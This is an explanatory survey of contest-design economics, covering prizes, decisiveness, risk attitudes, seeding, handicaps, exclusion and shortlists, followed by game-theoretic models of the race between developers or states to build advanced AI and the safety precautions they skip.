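| Rule | Rivals | Boxes opened in equilibrium | Average boxes opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips | 1 | 25 | 36 |
| Share of chips | 7 | 38 | 35 |
| Most chips wins | 1 | 45 | 38 |
| Most chips wins | 7 | 61 | 51 |

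In theory, both changes should have made people take more risk, but neither had a clear effect alone. People took much more risk only when they faced seven rivals under the fully decisive rule. A designer might therefore reduce gambling by making a crowded contest less decisive, but the experiment gives little reason to expect the same with only two contestants. Everyone had the same 100 boxes, so the experiment measured risk-taking, not whether the most able person won.

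### Able but cautious contestants

Differences in how much contestants dislike risk can affect who wins, even if nobody can choose a riskier method. Effort is a gamble because a contestant gives up money for certain in return for a chance at a prize. Sahm (2010), in *The Contest Winner*, asks when a bold but less able contestant will beat a more able, more cautious one. The model is a lottery contest between two people, with ability multiplying the effect of effort. Decisiveness stays at r = 1, and the designer can change only the prize.

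Caution affects a contestant's effort in two opposite ways. A cautious contestant is reluctant to work for an uncertain prize and so puts in less effort, which Sahm calls the gambling effect. But more effort also makes losing less likely, so a cautious contestant may instead try harder, which is the self-protection effect. The gambling effect is stronger unless the contestant is already well ahead, so a clear favourite who becomes slightly more cautious may win more often.

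Sahm measures caution by a coefficient, α, and assumes that wealth doesn't affect a person's attitude to a given gamble. Suppose α is 1 for the cautious contestant and 0.25 for the bold one, with money measured in millions of dollars. The cautious one would accept $380,000 for certain in place of an even chance of $1 million, while the bold one would want $469,000. The cautious contestant is also twice as able, so each dollar they spend counts as much as two dollars from the bold one.

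| Prize | Spending by the abler, cautious contestant | Spending by the less able, bold contestant | Total effort | Abler contestant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $237,000 | $196,000 | $433,000 | 70.7% |
| $2m | $462,000 | $353,000 | $815,000 | 72.3% |
| $4m | $518,000 | $887,000 | $1,405,000 | 53.8% |
| $6m | $284,000 | $1,425,000 | $1,709,000 | 28.5% |
| $8m | $156,000 | $1,687,000 | $1,843,000 | 15.6% |

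If neither contestant minded risk, the abler one would win two times in three whatever the prize. Here its chance of winning peaks at a prize of about $1.9 million and falls below half at about $4.2 million. Total effort keeps rising with the prize, because the bold contestant adds more effort than the cautious one cuts. The size of the prize therefore creates a trade-off between total effort and selection. Raising it beyond about $1.9 million increases effort but makes selection worse, whereas raising r past the effort peak reduces effort but improves selection.

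March and Sahm, in *Contests as Selection Mechanisms*, derive the exact condition. With a prize of V, the abler contestant is at least as likely to win if the ratio of its ability to its rival's is no smaller than φ(α₁)/φ(α₂), where α₁ is the abler contestant's coefficient, α₂ is the bolder one's, and

φ(α) = α(1 + e^(−αV)) / (1 − e^(−αV))

When the prize is tiny, φ is almost the same for both contestants, so the abler one is the favourite. As the prize grows, the ratio φ(α₁)/φ(α₂) approaches α₁/α₂, which is 4 in the example. If α₁/α₂ is larger than the ratio of abilities, the bold contestant therefore becomes the favourite once the prize is large enough. If the ability ratio is at least as large as α₁/α₂, a bigger prize always helps the abler contestant. A designer who doesn't know which ratio is larger can't tell whether raising the prize will improve selection.

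To test the theory, March and Sahm ran an experiment with 192 students in Munich. They first measured caution by offering each student ten choices between a guaranteed 180 points and a gamble that paid either 400 points or nothing. The chance of winning the gamble rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone indifferent to risk would take the guaranteed points four times, but the students took them about five times on average.

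The students then played 30 lottery contests against randomly chosen opponents, with 600 points to spend in each. The prize was 200 points in the first 20 contests and 1,000 points, worth €10, in the last ten. In half the sessions, every point bought one ticket. In the other half, one student in each pair got two tickets per point, and students swapped roles partway through. Before choosing how much to spend, each student saw how many times the opponent had taken the certain amount.

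At the lower prize, compared with when both students were equally able, the bolder student's chance of winning was about 21 percentage points lower when they were the less able of the two and 24 points higher when they were the more able. The next table shows how the larger prize changed the bolder student's chance. The gap in caution is how many more times the opponent had taken the guaranteed amount than the bolder student had.

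| Bolder student's ability | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as opponent's | +8.2 points | +9.7 | +2.6 | −3.5 |
| Lower | +3.6 | +2.1 | +2.6 | −4.4 |
| Higher | +7.2 | +10.0 | +7.2 | +12.9 |

A larger prize helped bold students who were abler than their opponents, and bold students who were equally able if the gap in caution was small. The middle row matters most for selection, and none of its changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. Less able students did somewhat better against more cautious opponents, but they never became the favourites.

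The theory predicts a far larger effect than the experiment found. For a bold student who chose the certain amount five times and faced an abler opponent who chose it seven times, Sahm's formula gives a 28% chance of winning at the lower prize and 77% at the higher one, using the middle values of α that March and Sahm's ranges imply. Bold students' actual chances with a gap of 2 rose by about 2 percentage points. In the theory, bold contestants gain because abler, cautious ones hold back as the prize grows, but the abler students in the experiment spent about as large a share of the higher prize as of the lower one.

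The way the theory models caution may also exaggerate the effect. When March and Sahm assumed that people judge gambles in proportion to their wealth, the effect had the same direction but was usually much smaller. They suggest that a prize larger than €10 might still make the bold student the favourite. They also argue that large pay rises on promotion could favour men over equally able women, since women are more cautious on average in many studies. The experiment supports the idea that boldness can help a contestant win, but it gives no direct evidence that realistic prizes lead organisations to choose less able people.

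### Who enters the contest

Changing a contest's rules may also change who enters. *The Ponds Dilemma* (Morgan, Sisak and Várdy, 2015) studies a large population in which each person must choose between two contests. People also have personal reasons for preferring one contest, such as its location. Measured performance is ability plus luck, and the best performers in each contest win equal prizes. "More meritocratic" again means more decisive, so this result does concern r.

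If the alternative to competing is a fixed payment, more able people are always more likely to enter, because they have a better chance of winning. If the alternative is another contest, ability helps in both, so the choice depends on where it helps more. When the two contests differ only in how meritocratic they are, people with a good chance of winning prefer the more meritocratic one, because bad luck is less likely to keep them from winning a prize, and people who need good luck to win prefer the other. But the most able will win in either contest and the least able will lose in either, so both groups choose mostly for personal reasons and split about evenly.

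Unless people choose mainly for personal reasons, the more meritocratic contest attracts less than half of the population. It still attracts about half of the very weakest people, so they make up a larger share of its entrants than of the population. Suppose 1,000 people choose as follows.

| Group | Ability | More meritocratic contest | Less meritocratic contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strong people | 3 | 55 | 45 |
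| 600 people who need some luck | 2 | 180 | 420 |
| 300 people with almost no chance | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| Average ability of entrants | | 1.75 | 1.83 |

The more meritocratic contest attracts more of the strong people, but it deters so many of the middle group that its entrants are weaker on average. Morgan and colleagues show that this can happen in equilibrium, though it doesn't always.

A larger prize can also lower the average ability of entrants. It attracts the most able people, who expect to win it, and so raises the performance needed to win. This higher standard matters most to people of middling ability, who may prefer the contest with the smaller prize and the lower standard. The weakest people expect to win neither prize and split about evenly between the two contests. Offering more prizes, by contrast, lowers the standard and attracts mainly people of middling ability.

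Most of the analysis treats effort as fixed. When people choose their effort, Morgan and colleagues prove the same patterns only for contests that are nearly alike, though their simulations suggest the patterns hold more widely.

The average entrant can be weaker without the winner being weaker. The entrants who lower the average have almost no chance of winning, and a more accurate rule reduces that chance further. *On the Merits of Meritocracy*, a related paper on career choice by Morgan, Sisak and Várdy, finds that a more meritocratic profession always attracts the most able people. The average matters more to an employer who hires all entrants and later promotes only a few.

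## Stages, handicaps and exclusion as other instruments

A designer who wants more effort could split the contest into rounds, favour some contestants or keep some out, instead of making the contest less decisive. Most of these changes also involve a trade-off between total effort and picking the strongest contestant. A few avoid it, but they usually require the designer to know a lot about the contestants' strengths.

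### One stage or two

*Incentives and selection in promotion contests* (Stracke, Höchtl and colleagues, 2014) compares a single contest with a two-round knockout for four workers, two strong and two weak. The workers all know who is strong, but the employer doesn't. Every contest is a lottery contest (r = 1). The employer wants high total effort and wants either strong worker to win.

Suppose effort is twice as burdensome for a weak worker as for a strong one, so the promotion is worth 100 hours of extra work to the strong worker and 50 to the weak one. The formulas of Stracke and colleagues then give these results.

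| Format | Total effort | Chance of a strong winner |
|---|---|---|
| One contest among all four | 50.0 hours | 100% |
| Knockout, random pairing | 56.1 hours | 79% |
| Knockout, strong against weak in round one | 55.0 hours | 86% |
| Knockout, like against like in round one | 58.3 hours | 67% |

In the single contest, the strong workers put in 25 hours each and the weak ones do nothing. A weak worker's first hour would add about a 2% chance of winning a promotion worth 50 hours, so the expected gain would only just match the hour worked. In the knockout, a weak worker faces one rival at a time, who may also be weak. With random pairing, the weak workers contribute 9 of the 56 hours, while the strong workers' total falls by 3 hours.

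The number of rounds matters here only because the workers are unequal. If all four were strong, both formats would produce 75 hours. Stracke and colleagues prove that with any inequality, the randomly paired knockout produces more effort than the single contest but is less likely to pick a strong winner. If effort costs the weak workers only 1.5 times as much as the strong ones, the knockout raises total effort from 60 to 62 hours and lowers the chance of a strong winner from 80% to 69%.

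A knockout sacrifices a lot of selection accuracy for the extra effort it produces. In the first example, the employer gains about 0.3 hours for each percentage point it gives up in the chance of picking the strongest contestant. In the two-firm race with ω = 0.5, lowering r from 2 towards the effort peak gained 1.5% of the prize per point, which would be 1.5 hours here. The comparison is rough because the two contests have different sets of contestants. But the employer can run a knockout without knowing who is strong.

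An employer who has some idea of which workers are strong can also choose the first-round pairings, which is called seeding. If the two strong workers meet in the first round, one weak worker is certain to reach the final, so that round does not help selection. Pairing each strong worker with a weak one often sends both strong workers to the final, but these lopsided matches produce little effort.

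This conflict can disappear in a fully decisive contest. Stracke and colleagues discuss a 2012 study by Groh, Moldovanu, Sela and Sunde, who found that in an all-pay knockout, pairing strong with weak is better for both goals. A weak worker expects no profit from an all-pay final, whoever the opponent is, and so has no reason to try to reach the final. If strong meets weak in the example, the two strong workers reach the final almost without effort and then put in 100 hours in total. If like meets like, total effort is 87.5 hours and a strong worker wins 75% of the time. Stracke and colleagues think promotion contests are rarely this decisive.

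### A laboratory test of seeding

Höchtl, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2011), in *Incentives vs. Selection in Promotion Tournaments*, tested the two seedings with 160 students in Innsbruck. Groups of four played a two-round knockout for a prize of 240 points. In each match, both players bought balls that went into an urn, and the owner of a randomly drawn ball advanced. A ball cost strong players 1 point. It cost weak players 1.5 points in six of the eight sessions and 2.5 points in the other two. Each student played the knockout 30 times under only one of the seedings, with new opponents each time.

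| Cost to weak players | First-round pairing | Predicted total effort | Actual total effort | Predicted strong winners | Actual strong winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Like against like | 152 | 304 | 60% | 52% |
| 1.5 | Strong against weak | 146 | 322 | 74% | 71% |
| 2.5 | Like against like | 133 | 275 | 71% | 62% |
| 2.5 | Strong against weak | 124 | 247 | 92% | 85% |

The effect on selection was large and close to the prediction, but the effect on effort is much less certain. When a ball cost weak players 1.5 points, effort was slightly higher with the pairing that was predicted to reduce it, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.51, compared with 0.049 for selection). When a ball cost them 2.5 points, effort moved in the predicted direction, but each pairing had only one session of 20 students.

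Students bought about twice as many balls as predicted, and weak players were the main reason the effort prediction failed. At a cost of 1.5, a weak player facing a strong opponent in the first round was predicted to buy 6 balls, but the average was 32. The discouragement that was supposed to reduce total effort in those matches was mostly absent. Total effort fell as the students gained experience, but even in the last ten rounds it was higher at this cost when strong players faced weak ones.

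### Handicaps

A handicap changes how the rules count a contestant's effort, by multiplying it or adding a fixed head start. *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2016) describes an example of each: California gives small firms a 5% discount when it compares bids for highway contracts, and the University of Michigan added 20 points out of 150 to the scores of minority applicants.

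Deng, Fang and colleagues (2023) show in *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests* that when a designer cares only about the total effort of two players, the best scoring rule exactly offsets their initial inequality. Suppose the drug race is a lottery contest, and the patent is worth $8 million to one firm and $4 million to the other. If the designer counts each dollar from the weaker firm as two, the stronger firm still spends twice as much as its rival, so their scores are equal. The stronger firm's chance of winning falls from 67% to 50%, and total effort rises from $2.67 million to $3 million.

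With this kind of handicap, greater decisiveness no longer discourages the weaker firm, which explains Ewerhart's result that a designer who can favour one of two contestants gets more effort from a higher r. When the handicap gives both firms an equal chance of winning, total effort is (1 + ω)r/4 times the stronger firm's prize for r up to 2. In the example, total effort rises from $1.5 million at r = 0.5 to $3 million at r = 1 and $6 million at r = 2, but the stronger firm still wins only half the time.

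A designer who also cares about selection can choose a smaller handicap, but the two-firm formulas limit what it can achieve. With any multiplier, the weaker firm still spends ω times as much as the stronger one on average, and no more than it expects to win, so total effort can't exceed

(1 + ω)(1 − p₁)

which is the line that the unhandicapped race follows once the weaker firm starts to stay out. At ω = 0.5, a handicap lets the designer continue along it, from a 72% chance and $3.33 million all the way to 50% and $6 million. The price is still one percentage point for every $120,000.

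In very uneven races, a handicap can raise total effort without reducing the stronger firm's chance of winning. At ω = 0.2, changing r alone yields a total effort of at most $1.34 million, and the stronger firm wins 82.4% of the time. If the designer raises r from 0.96 to 1.21 and counts each dollar from the weaker firm as $1.40, the stronger firm's chance stays at 82.4% but total effort rises to $1.69 million. The handicap keeps the weaker firm competing, and the higher r gives both firms more reason to spend.

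### Levelling against lowering decisiveness

Levelling a contest and making it less decisive can have the same effect on who wins but opposite effects on effort. Suppose two firms that value the patent at $8 million and $1.6 million compete in a lottery contest. Each change in the table reduces the stronger firm's chance of winning from five in six to two in three.

| Change | Stronger firm's chance | Total effort | Total as a share of $8m |
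|---|---|---|---|
| None (ω = 0.2, r = 1) | 83.3% | $1.33m | 0.167 |
| Raise the weaker firm's value to $4m (ω = 0.5) | 66.7% | $2.67m | 0.333 |
| Count the weaker firm's spending 2.5 times | 66.7% | $2.13m | 0.267 |
| Cut the stronger firm's value to $3.2m (ω = 0.5) | 66.7% | $1.07m | 0.133 |
| Lower r to 0.43 | 66.7% | $0.92m | 0.115 |

A closer race gives both firms more reason to spend, but with a lower r, each extra dollar has less effect on who wins. Before any change, spending 1% more raises a firm's chance of winning by 0.14 percentage points. This rises to 0.22 points if the designer raises ω to 0.5, but falls to 0.10 points if r is lowered to 0.43 instead. Effort in this race peaks at r = 0.96, so a slight cut in r would have increased effort, but 0.43 is far below the peak.

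Levelling the contest by helping the weaker firm doubles total effort, while levelling it by holding back the stronger firm reduces total effort by a fifth, even though ω ends up at 0.5 either way. Helping the weaker firm may also make it better at research, in which case the designer loses less when it wins. Increasing only the role of luck makes the weaker firm more likely to win without improving either firm.

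### Head starts and winning margins

A fixed head start isn't subject to the limit on multipliers, because it changes the ratio of the firms' spending. But in a lottery contest, if the designer credits the weaker of the $8 million and $4 million firms with $500,000 that it hasn't spent, that firm cuts its own spending by $500,000. The stronger firm doesn't change its budget, so the winning chances stay the same and total effort falls. Franke and colleagues find that the best multiplier always produces more effort in a lottery contest than the best set of head starts.

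In an all-pay auction, a head start for the weaker contestant is a very effective way to raise effort. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, propose that the strongest contestant should win only if it beats everyone else by a set margin. If the margin is less than the difference between the two highest values, the strongest contestant adds the margin to every budget it would have chosen, and its rivals behave as before. Each contestant's chance of winning therefore stays the same, and the extra effort comes entirely out of the strongest contestant's profit.

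The next table compares these rules in the race with values of $8 million and $4 million.

| Rule | Stronger firm's chance | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest | 67% | $2.67m |
| Lottery contest, weaker firm's spending counts double | 50% | $3m |
| All-pay auction | 75% | $3m |
| All-pay auction, weaker firm's spending counts double | 50% | $6m |
| All-pay auction, stronger firm must win by almost $4m | 75% | $7m |
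| Stronger firm wins only if it spends almost $8m | 100% | $8m |

The last rule removes the trade-off because the stronger firm always wins and spends almost as much as the patent is worth to it. Franke and colleagues show that a designer can get the same result in an all-pay auction by combining a multiplier with a head start.

Such a rule can fail if the designer misjudges how much the firms value the patent. If the stronger firm values it at only $7 million, it won't spend nearly $8 million to get it, so it spends nothing and the weaker firm wins for free. Gale and Stegeman also note that if a politician used this rule with lobbyists, the single large payment would look like a bribe. The rule with a winning margin leaves some uncertainty about who wins.

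### Favouring the early leader

A head start can improve selection even if the designer doesn't know who is stronger, as long as there is an earlier round to learn from. *Selecting the Best when Selection is Hard* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2022) studies two workers who compete twice for a promotion. Performance is ability plus luck, and the employer sees only who did better in each round. The employer can add a bonus to the first-round winner's performance in the second round, and the worker with the higher second-round result, including any bonus, gets the promotion.

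Without a bonus for the first-round winner, the second round doesn't improve selection. If the same worker wins both rounds, the employer would have chosen that worker anyway, and if each wins one, the employer has no reason to prefer either. With a bonus, the first-round loser has to win the second round by a clear margin, which is better evidence of ability than a narrow win.

Suppose luck is normally distributed and the abler worker wins a single round 76% of the time. The best bonus raises that worker's chance of promotion to 82%, according to the formula of Drugov and colleagues. An employer who could measure both performances exactly and add them up would do only slightly better, at 84%.

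Drugov and colleagues prove that the best bonus for the first-round winner does not shrink to zero as luck becomes more important, even though that winner is then little more than the luckier worker. The first-round result becomes weak evidence of ability, but so does a narrow second-round win by the other worker, and the best bonus depends on the balance between the two. If luck is normally distributed, the best bonus is about 0.8 standard deviations of the difference in the workers' luck, almost regardless of how much their abilities differ. If the abler worker wins a single round only 52% of the time, a bonus of this size raises the chance to 52.6%. The gain is small, but the employer can get most of it without knowing how much luck matters.

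The bonus can also increase effort. Drugov and colleagues show that when effort adds to performance and the workers don't know who is abler, both make the same effort in each round, so effort doesn't interfere with selection. Their equations imply that if luck is normally distributed and dominates ability, and the cost of effort rises with its square, the bonus cuts second-round effort by 27%, because a close finish becomes less likely. But it also gives both workers a reason to try in the first round, which would otherwise count for nothing. Total effort over the two rounds is 30% higher than without a bonus.

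This avoids the trade-off because the employer gets a second observation and uses it well. It might not work if workers know their own abilities. Drugov and colleagues leave that case open, because an able worker might then value the bonus more or less than a weak one does, and so put more or less effort into winning it in the first round.

### Keeping the strongest contestant out

The most drastic handicap is exclusion. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, argue that a politician who wants as much money as possible from lobbyists may do best to exclude the one who values the political prize most. This is known as the exclusion principle.

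Suppose three firms compete in an all-pay auction for a patent worth $10 million to one of them and $4 million to each of the others. If one of the weaker firms stays out, total effort is 4 × (10 + 4)/(2 × 10), or $2.8 million, and the strongest firm wins 80% of the time. Other equilibria exist because the two weaker firms value the patent equally, but Gale and Stegeman note that total effort is below $4 million in all of them. If the designer bars the strongest firm, the other two are evenly matched and their total effort is $4 million.

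The designer therefore gains $1.2 million of effort but gives up any chance that the strongest firm wins. Exclusion raises total effort only if the remaining firms are close rivals. In this example, the third firm must value the patent at more than about $3.1 million. If it valued the patent at $3 million instead of $4 million, barring the strongest firm would reduce total effort from $2.8 million to $2.6 million.

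A less decisive rule achieves part of the same gain with much less harm to selection. With values of $10 million, $4 million and $4 million, a lottery contest produces $3.33 million of effort and the strongest firm wins 67% of the time. Excluding that firm would reduce effort to $2 million. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) shows that, in general, the exclusion principle doesn't apply to lottery contests. The weaker firms still compete when the strongest firm takes part, so excluding it would do little to encourage them and would remove its own large contribution.

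Excluding the strongest contestant is also a poor choice for a designer who can use handicaps. If the designer admits the strongest firm and one other, and requires the strongest to win by almost $6 million, total effort is close to $8.8 million and the strongest firm still wins 80% of the time. Gale and Stegeman prove that a designer who uses such margins should never exclude the strongest contestant, though excluding some of the weaker ones may help. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, in *Lottery versus all-pay auction contests*, find that the exclusion principle also no longer applies when the designer can choose the best multipliers.

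The principle also depends on everyone knowing the values. *A note on the Exclusion Principle* shows that the principle fails if the designer knows only that the values are independent draws from the same distribution, provided that distribution has a monotonic hazard rate, as the uniform and normal do. To gain from exclusion, a designer would therefore need to know who the strongest contestant is and be sure that the others are closely matched, and a designer with that much information could usually do better with a handicap.

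### More contestants or a shortlist

A designer can change the number of contestants without knowing who is strong. In the model of *Hierarchies and Promotions in Political Institutions*, where nobody knows their own ability, adding a third contestant improves selection without reducing anyone's effort. Each contestant after the third makes a close finish with the best rival less likely, so everyone has less reason to try. The paper concludes that two-person contests are generally a poor choice for a designer who cares about both effort and selection, unless adding people is very costly.

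The effect of a still larger field depends on whose effort matters. If ability and luck are normally distributed and the cost of effort rises with its square, the model's formula implies that each person in a field of ten makes 45% less effort than in a field of two. With five times as many people, total effort is still 2.7 times as high, and so is the winner's expected ability, measured from the average. An employer who benefits from everyone's work therefore faces no trade-off, while one who benefits mainly from the winner's effort does. The paper finds that a more valuable promotion makes a larger field better for the first employer and a smaller one better for the second.

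If the designer can judge ability in advance, a shortlist makes it possible to draw on a large pool of candidates but run a small contest. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) was motivated by platforms such as Kaggle, where AI coding tools have made entry so easy that judging every submission is slow and costly. In the paper's model, each contestant's ability is private and the best performance wins. The organiser admits only the most able contestants and announces the ability of the strongest person excluded.

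Suppose each extra unit of performance is as hard to produce as the last, and the ablest possible contestant would produce at most 100 units to win the prize. In a very large pool, the best performance averages 50 units if everyone competes, 60 if the organiser admits only the ablest three people and 67 if only the ablest two. The finalists work harder because they know their rivals are also very able. Total performance is about 100 units in every case, because the finalists' extra work replaces the work of those excluded.

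In equilibrium, the most able finalist always performs best. A shortlist based on accurate measures of ability therefore raises the best performance without reducing total performance or making the winner less able. By contrast, the exclusion principle raises effort by removing the most able contestant.

Whether the organiser announces the cut-off may matter. In *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the organiser doesn't announce it. Two finalists are again best for the highest individual effort, but total effort now depends on the size of the shortlist. In a large pool, the best size is never more than about 32% of the entrants, and all but one of the finalists should get equal prizes. According to the 2026 paper, however, models of this kind often can't guarantee that an equilibrium exists, so its own results are a safer guide.

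In practice, organisers have to estimate ability from past results or ratings. The 2026 paper simulated this with ratings that gave ability a weight of 60% and random noise a weight of 40%. A contest with two finalists still produced a better top performance than an open contest. But with ratings this noisy, the organiser will sometimes exclude the strongest contestant before the contest begins, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened in the simulations.

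## How models of the AI race treat strength, luck and decisiveness

Several researchers have applied contest theory to the race to build advanced AI, mostly to work out how dangerous the race is. In their models, a developer can usually get ahead by being less careful, so effort means anything a developer does to go faster, including skipping safety work. Strength is the capability a developer already has, such as computing power, talent and research progress. Decisiveness is how reliably better performance leads to being first. The more capable developer is called the frontrunner and the less capable one the laggard.

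Most of these models replace Tullock's formula with a logistic one. If two developers have performances k₁ and k₂, the first one's chance of winning is

p₁ = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. Unlike Tullock's formula, this one depends on the difference between the performances, not their ratio. The two formulas are the same if effort is e^k and r equals m. But each model measures performance in its own units, so a value of m in one can't be compared with a value in another, or with the values of r in the drug race.

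### Capability against skipped precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the first of these models. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works rather than causing a disaster.

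A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds one, a team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, so losing is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. When µ is 4, that is small compared with the usual differences in capability, but when µ is 0.5, it is enough to overtake any rival that keeps its precautions. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1.

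| Maximum capability, µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Risk falls as capability matters more in deciding who wins, because skipping precautions is less likely to change the result. This is a version of the discouragement effect, but here competing less hard means taking more precautions.

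The most capable team wins in every cell of the table. If nobody knows any capabilities, all teams choose the same level of safety, so the most capable team has the highest score. If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams choose more safety but keep part of their advantage. If all capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the frontrunner's safety equals its lead. With a lead of 0.3, for example, it takes a 70% risk of disaster, and the trailing team would gain nothing by trying to overtake it.

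Raising µ therefore changes how dangerous the race is but not who wins. The race is fully decisive whatever the value of µ, like an all-pay auction, and µ determines how unequal the teams tend to be. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no luck once the teams have their capabilities, so it can't show how luck would affect the ablest team's chances.

### Adding luck to the race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that depends partly on luck. Two states compete to build a powerful military technology, which could be an AI system, and the logistic formula turns their scores into chances of winning. Armstrong and colleagues' model, which has no luck, is the special case in which m is infinite.

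If enmity is 1, a state's expected payoff is its chance of winning times its safety level. Cutting safety slightly raises its chance of winning but makes each win less valuable. The two effects balance when

safety = 1 / (m × the state's chance of losing)

or the state chooses full safety if this comes to more than 1. The laggard has a higher chance of losing, so it takes fewer precautions. The next table solves the model for two states that know each other's capability, when the frontrunner's lead is 0.5.

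| Decisiveness, m | Frontrunner's safety | Laggard's safety | Frontrunner wins | Frontrunner wins without a disaster | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 62% | 62% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 64% | 64% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 69% | 44% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 80% | 39% | 58% |
| Infinite | 0.50 | 0.00 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A less decisive race makes the frontrunner less likely to win, as in the drug race, but the effect is small at first because both states change their behaviour. At m = 5, the frontrunner would win 92% of the time if both kept full safety, but it wins 69% of the time because it uses much of its lead to be safer than its rival. Lowering m from 5 to 2 reduces its chance of winning by only 5 percentage points and cuts the chance of disaster from 47% to 8%, so it is more likely to win without a disaster.

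When capabilities are public, the chance of disaster is highest at a finite level of decisiveness, m. In a fully decisive race, the laggard takes no precautions, but this does no harm because it never wins. If luck plays a small part, the laggard sometimes wins and can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore prove only that a fully decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck. For the other two cases, in which states know only their own capability or nobody's, the paper proves that more decisiveness always means more risk, unless the risk is zero.

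Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that luck can reverse one of Armstrong and colleagues' conclusions. With high enmity and a large enough µ, a fully decisive race is more dangerous when capabilities are public than when they are private, because rivals who discover they are close race harder. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, this holds only when m is above about 6, and below that, publishing capabilities makes the race safer.

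Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be low when researchers have to search a wide range of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology improves on an existing one. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates were much more precise, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war, which would have raised the value of winning regardless of the physics.

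### Pausing or racing towards superintelligence

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would benefit from accepting a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every economically relevant field. In their model, each of two states either pauses, which means full safety, or races at a safety level, s, of 0.85. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which they base on surveys of experts.

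If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the amount of uncertainty, so 1/σ is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 1, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 cuts the frontrunner's chance from 88% to 62%.

More uncertainty also weakens the reason to race. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where

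B = (1 − s)/σ

With s at 0.85, B is 0.3 when σ is 0.5 and 0.075 when σ is 2. Racing alone therefore improves a state's odds by 35% in the more decisive race, but only 8% in the less decisive one. A winner that raced has a 15% risk of losing control, whatever σ is.

Whether racing is worthwhile also depends on what the states stand to lose. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs both states C, which can be greater than 1 because the damage may exceed anything a state could gain. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard prefers to pause too when

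C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−B)) × P / (1 − s) − 1

The frontrunner's condition is the same, except that its chance of losing, 1 − P, replaces P. The laggard is more likely to lose, so it must fear catastrophe more than the frontrunner does before it will pause. The threshold is different for a state whose rival is racing, and it is usually higher at the levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot.

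These thresholds produce four kinds of outcome. When C is high enough, both states pause. When C is low and the states are close, both race. In between, either mutual pausing or mutual racing can be stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. In the fourth, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the frontrunner is far enough ahead to pause but the laggard races to catch up.

How extra uncertainty affects the frontrunner depends on whether it moves the race from one kind of outcome to another. The table compares three races in which the winner takes everything (W = 1) and C = 2.

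| Lead, Δ | Uncertainty, σ | What the states do | Frontrunner wins | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Both race | 73% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Both pause | 62% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Only the laggard races | 82% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Both pause | 82% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Both pause | 88% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | Both pause | 62% | 0% |

When the lead is 0.3, doubling the uncertainty doesn't hurt the frontrunner. It makes a given lead count for less, but it also causes the laggard to stop racing, and the two effects cancel out. When the lead is 0.1, the frontrunner wins less often but no longer risks losing control when it wins, and its chance of a safe win stays at 62%. When the lead is 1 and both states would have paused anyway, extra uncertainty only moves wins from the frontrunner to the laggard.

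Less decisiveness therefore worsens selection in this model, and it improves safety only if someone would otherwise have raced. The exact cancellation at a lead of 0.3 results from the numbers chosen, but it shows that the winner can't be predicted from the formula for P alone, because the laggard's reaction can matter as much as the added luck.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their equations one state always wins, so σ measures only how much luck affects which one. A real chance that neither could succeed would reduce the expected gain from racing without necessarily making the laggard more likely to win. Their "pause" is closer to developing the technology with every precaution than to stopping work, because two states that both pause still compete, and one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence.

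Whether fear of catastrophe can slow a race depends on how the model treats catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses makes its own win safe, so a higher C makes pausing more attractive. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two equal players decide when to deploy, and a catastrophe causes both the same loss whoever deploys first. The loss therefore cancels out of the decision, and even an enormous one doesn't delay deployment.

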